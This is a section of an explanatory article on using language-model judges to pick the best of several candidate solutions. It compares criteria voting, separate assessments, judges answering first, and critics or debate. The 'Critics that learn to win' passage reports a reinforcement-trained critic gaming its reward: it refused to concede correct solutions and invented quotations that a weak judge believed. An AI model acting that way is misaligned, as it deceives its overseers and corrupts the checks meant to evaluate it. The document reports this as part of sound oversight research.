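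These tests used ordinary samples, so they don't show which biases the criteria reduce. Another of Guan and Du's experiments suggests how a developer could counter a known bias. They added a sixth criterion, conciseness, and gave it up to three votes, while the others kept one each. With three votes for conciseness, the selected solutions were 13% to 16% shorter on AIME and 8% to 14% shorter on the Harvard–MIT problems. Accuracy never fell by more than three problems. The same method could offset a judge's known preference for long answers, provided that extra length isn't a sign of quality in the task.

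When each pair is judged in both orders, a knockout among eight candidates takes 70 judge calls with five criteria, compared with 14 for the generic question. Each call also includes two solutions, so if the solutions are much longer than the question, the judge reads about three and a half times as much text as it would when approving solutions separately on the same criteria.

### Assessing each answer alone before comparing

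Jeong and colleagues designed PREPAIR for judges that correctly describe the bad answer's flaw and then choose that answer anyway. The judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. It then compares the two answers with both assessments available.

One of their test instructions was to give an example illustrating artificial intelligence. One answer listed self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and other uses, while the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 explained and compared the two answers together, it chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it identified that only one example was required, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

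The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict, first on LLMBar's misleading pairs and then on the ordinary pairs in MT-Bench.

| Judge | LLMBar, plain comparison | LLMBar, PREPAIR | MT-Bench, plain comparison | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
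| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

PREPAIR made weak judges much more accurate on misleading pairs but barely helped GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose above 50%, which would matter in a bracket because deceptive answers spread from round to round when accuracy is below that level. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy also passed 50%, rising from 40.8% to 53.6%. These figures are averages over many kinds of misleading answer, so some kinds could still beat correct answers more than half the time.

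For most of the judges, the gain depended on assessing each answer without seeing the other. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the same two assessments with both answers in view, it was right on 68.7% of the misleading pairs, barely more than the 68.0% it got without assessments.

On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points each. At these rates, it raises overall accuracy for GPT-4o-mini only if misleading pairs make up more than about 24% of matches, and for GPT-4 only if they make up more than about 45%. Since misleading pairs are probably more common in later rounds, a system could use PREPAIR only in those rounds, when it would also have fewer candidates to assess.

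The judge can assess each candidate once and reuse the assessment in every match, so eight candidates need only eight extra calls. But if the assessment of a deceptive answer misses the flaw, it will favour that answer in every match, like any other candidate-attached bias. Writing a fresh assessment for each match would give the judge another chance to notice the flaw, but would require more calls.

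### Having the judge answer first

A judge that reads a solution before working out the answer may repeat the solution's mistake. Zhou calls this anchoring and tested it with accept/reject verdicts on school mathematics problems. The wrong answers were unusually convincing because they came from a model trained on its own verdicts.

Zhou first told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve each problem independently and reject the candidate if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the same judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and accept the candidate only if they matched. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the candidate both times. An 8B Llama judge accepted 3.5% under the same rule.

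The first result wasn't due to a lack of skill, because Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems. If a judge's answer is truly independent of the candidate, the judge can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate f is therefore at most its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − c,

where c is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the candidate got wrong. For Qwen3-4B the limit is about 7%. An acceptance rate of 71.9% therefore means that the candidate was influencing what was supposed to be an independent check.

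In the hexagon problem, a judge that works out its own answer before considering the candidates will reject F's 126 if it gets 42 inches, however neat F's numbered steps are. If it multiplies 21 by six and gets 126, it will accept F and reject A.

Exact matching doesn't work for programs, since two correct ones can look different. Zhou instead had the judge write its own solution before scoring each candidate. With 16 programs per problem and accept/reject selection, Qwen3-8B's judge–truth gap shrank from 37.8 to 22.7 points. Qwen3-1.7B's grew from 58.8 to 63.7, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A 14B judge had a gap of 22.5 points, so extra capability made little difference beyond the 8B model. As before, a smaller gap doesn't prove that the system picked more working programs.

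If the judge solves the question once before comparing candidates, and final answers can be matched, a candidate that matches the judge's answer always beats one that doesn't. The tournament therefore returns the judge's own answer whenever the pool contains it, so the comparisons add little. This works well only if the judge is better at solving the question than at comparing solutions.

GPT-5-mini seems to be better at comparing solutions than at solving problems. In Guan and Du's tests, its most common answer from eight tries was right for 53.3% of AIME problems. When it judged GPT-5.2's solutions on five criteria, the winning solution was right for 82.7% of problems, compared with 66.0% for a majority vote of the same solutions. It could evidently recognise correct solutions to problems that it often failed to solve, so accepting only answers that matched its own would waste much of that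 ability.

Essays have no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but leaves this for future work. Jeong and colleagues had already tried something close to a rubric. They had GPT-3.5 write criteria for each instruction before comparing the answers, which raised its accuracy on misleading pairs from 36.1% to 53.9%, nearly as much as PREPAIR did. Combining the two methods raised it to 58.3%. So setting criteria in advance can help even when a task has no final answer.

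### Why a second answer is not a critic

In a pairwise comparison, neither answer points out the other's mistakes, because the model wrote each one without seeing the other. In the hexagon problem, A explains why the perimeter is 42 inches, but not that F's 126 inches include 84 inches of edges inside the hexagon. The judge has to work that out alone, whereas a critic could point it out.

That may be why pairing solutions didn't protect the judge in Kenton and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, whereas adding a critic did.

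Debate takes the idea further by having models argue against each other in front of a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two models that could read the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and a judge that couldn't read it chose between the answers. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly.

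| Help given to the judge | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One model arguing for an assigned answer | 54% | 78% |
| Two models debating | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also sampled up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. This made judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when only one argued. Tournament candidates fall between these two cases because each contains an argument for its own answer but no rebuttal of its rival's, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

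The debaters also gave the judge evidence it didn't have, including quotations that a program had checked against the story. A tournament judge already has both answers in full, so a critic can help only by pointing out what the judge has missed.

### Critics when the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics in that situation. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and another copy argued that the solution was right or wrong, whichever it believed. A weaker judge then accepted or rejected the solution.

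The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, where the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the other two, it made no significant difference to the judge's overall performance. Without a critic, the judge had read the strong model's defence of its own solution, which tends to make judges more agreeable, so the benefit might be smaller for a judge that had read only the solution.

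Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it worked without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise took the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the rule, but a developer can test both conditions before adding a critic.

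In the three successful pairings, the judge was about as accurate as the critic, so a developer who has the budget to run the critic should also try using it as the judge. One reason to keep the two roles separate is that the critic model also wrote the solution, and most of its errors came from approving wrong solutions.

A single critique also provided the whole benefit. Letting the two sides reply to each other changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and didn't improve accuracy. A tournament therefore needs only one critique per candidate, which the system can reuse in every match.

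The research group Arcadia Alignment added critics to score-based best-of-n selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, chosen because it often failed them. A weaker Qwen model acted as the judge and scored the solutions. On the programming questions, selecting from more solutions raised the winning score but lowered accuracy, which is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. When the judge read a critique of each solution before scoring it, accuracy rose instead.

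Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. Having Sonnet think longer worked less well than debate on the programming questions and puzzles, but better on formal proofs. These results are preliminary because there were only 28 questions in total.

A critic can only report mistakes it finds. One program calculated the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two endpoints, its formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and so found no error in this case. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In another critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

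The true figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other. The second critique was therefore right that the program was wrong, but its arithmetic was wrong too, and the judge accepted it. A judge that accepts such confident objections could also reject a correct program.

### Critics that learn to win

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic trained by reinforcement learning can exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic's objections grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake.

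With the limits in place, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. But by the end of training, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because it earned more reward when the judge rejected them. With a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge tended to believe them.

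A critic in a tournament doesn't train against the judge, so it can't learn these habits. The judge may still penalise a candidate whose critique is longer or harsher than its rival's, and if the system reuses the critique, that penalty will recur in every match. Equal word limits are an easy precaution. It also makes sense to let the critic agree with a solution, as Elasky and colleagues do, because a critic that must object will invent flaws in correct answers.

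Of these experiments, only Khan and colleagues' debates gave the judge critiques of two competing answers, and that judge couldn't read the story. Ma and colleagues added a critic to pairwise comparisons and found that it made verdicts less consistent, but their critic challenged the judge's scores. A critic that examines the answers before the judge forms a view might work better.

### Comparing the costs and the errors addressed

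The table shows the number of model calls for a knockout among eight candidates if the judge makes every comparison in both orders. A plain knockout takes 14 calls. The counts assume that the system reuses assessments, critiques and the judge's own answer.

| Change | Calls | Error it addresses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five criteria | 70 | A vague standard lets style decide | The judge lacks a fact that the criteria depend on |
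| Each answer assessed alone | 22 | Surface appeal counts for more side by side | The assessment misses the flaw |
| Judge answers first | 15 | The judge follows a candidate into its mistake | The judge can't solve the problem |
| One critique per candidate | 22 | The judge overlooks a mistake | The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check its claims |

Having the judge answer first takes more compute than the number of calls suggests. Zhou allowed the judge up to 24,576 tokens, or word fragments, for its own solution to a programming problem, so one call could use more compute than many short verdicts. But if a program can match final answers, the judge doesn't need to make the 14 comparisons.

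Nobody has tested all four changes on the same pools, so their measured effects can't be ranked directly. Having the judge answer first reduced false positives by far the most, but on problems the judge could nearly always solve. It is the natural choice for similar questions. When a weaker model judges a stronger one, the five criteria have better support, because Guan and Du tested them in that setting.

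A system could also reserve the methods that need more compute for close matches. When Guan and Du examined the cases where their tournament passed over a correct answer, they often found that the criteria had split and a narrow majority had favored the wrong answer. If the criteria split three to two, the system could request a critique of each answer or have the judge solve the problem before deciding which answer advances.
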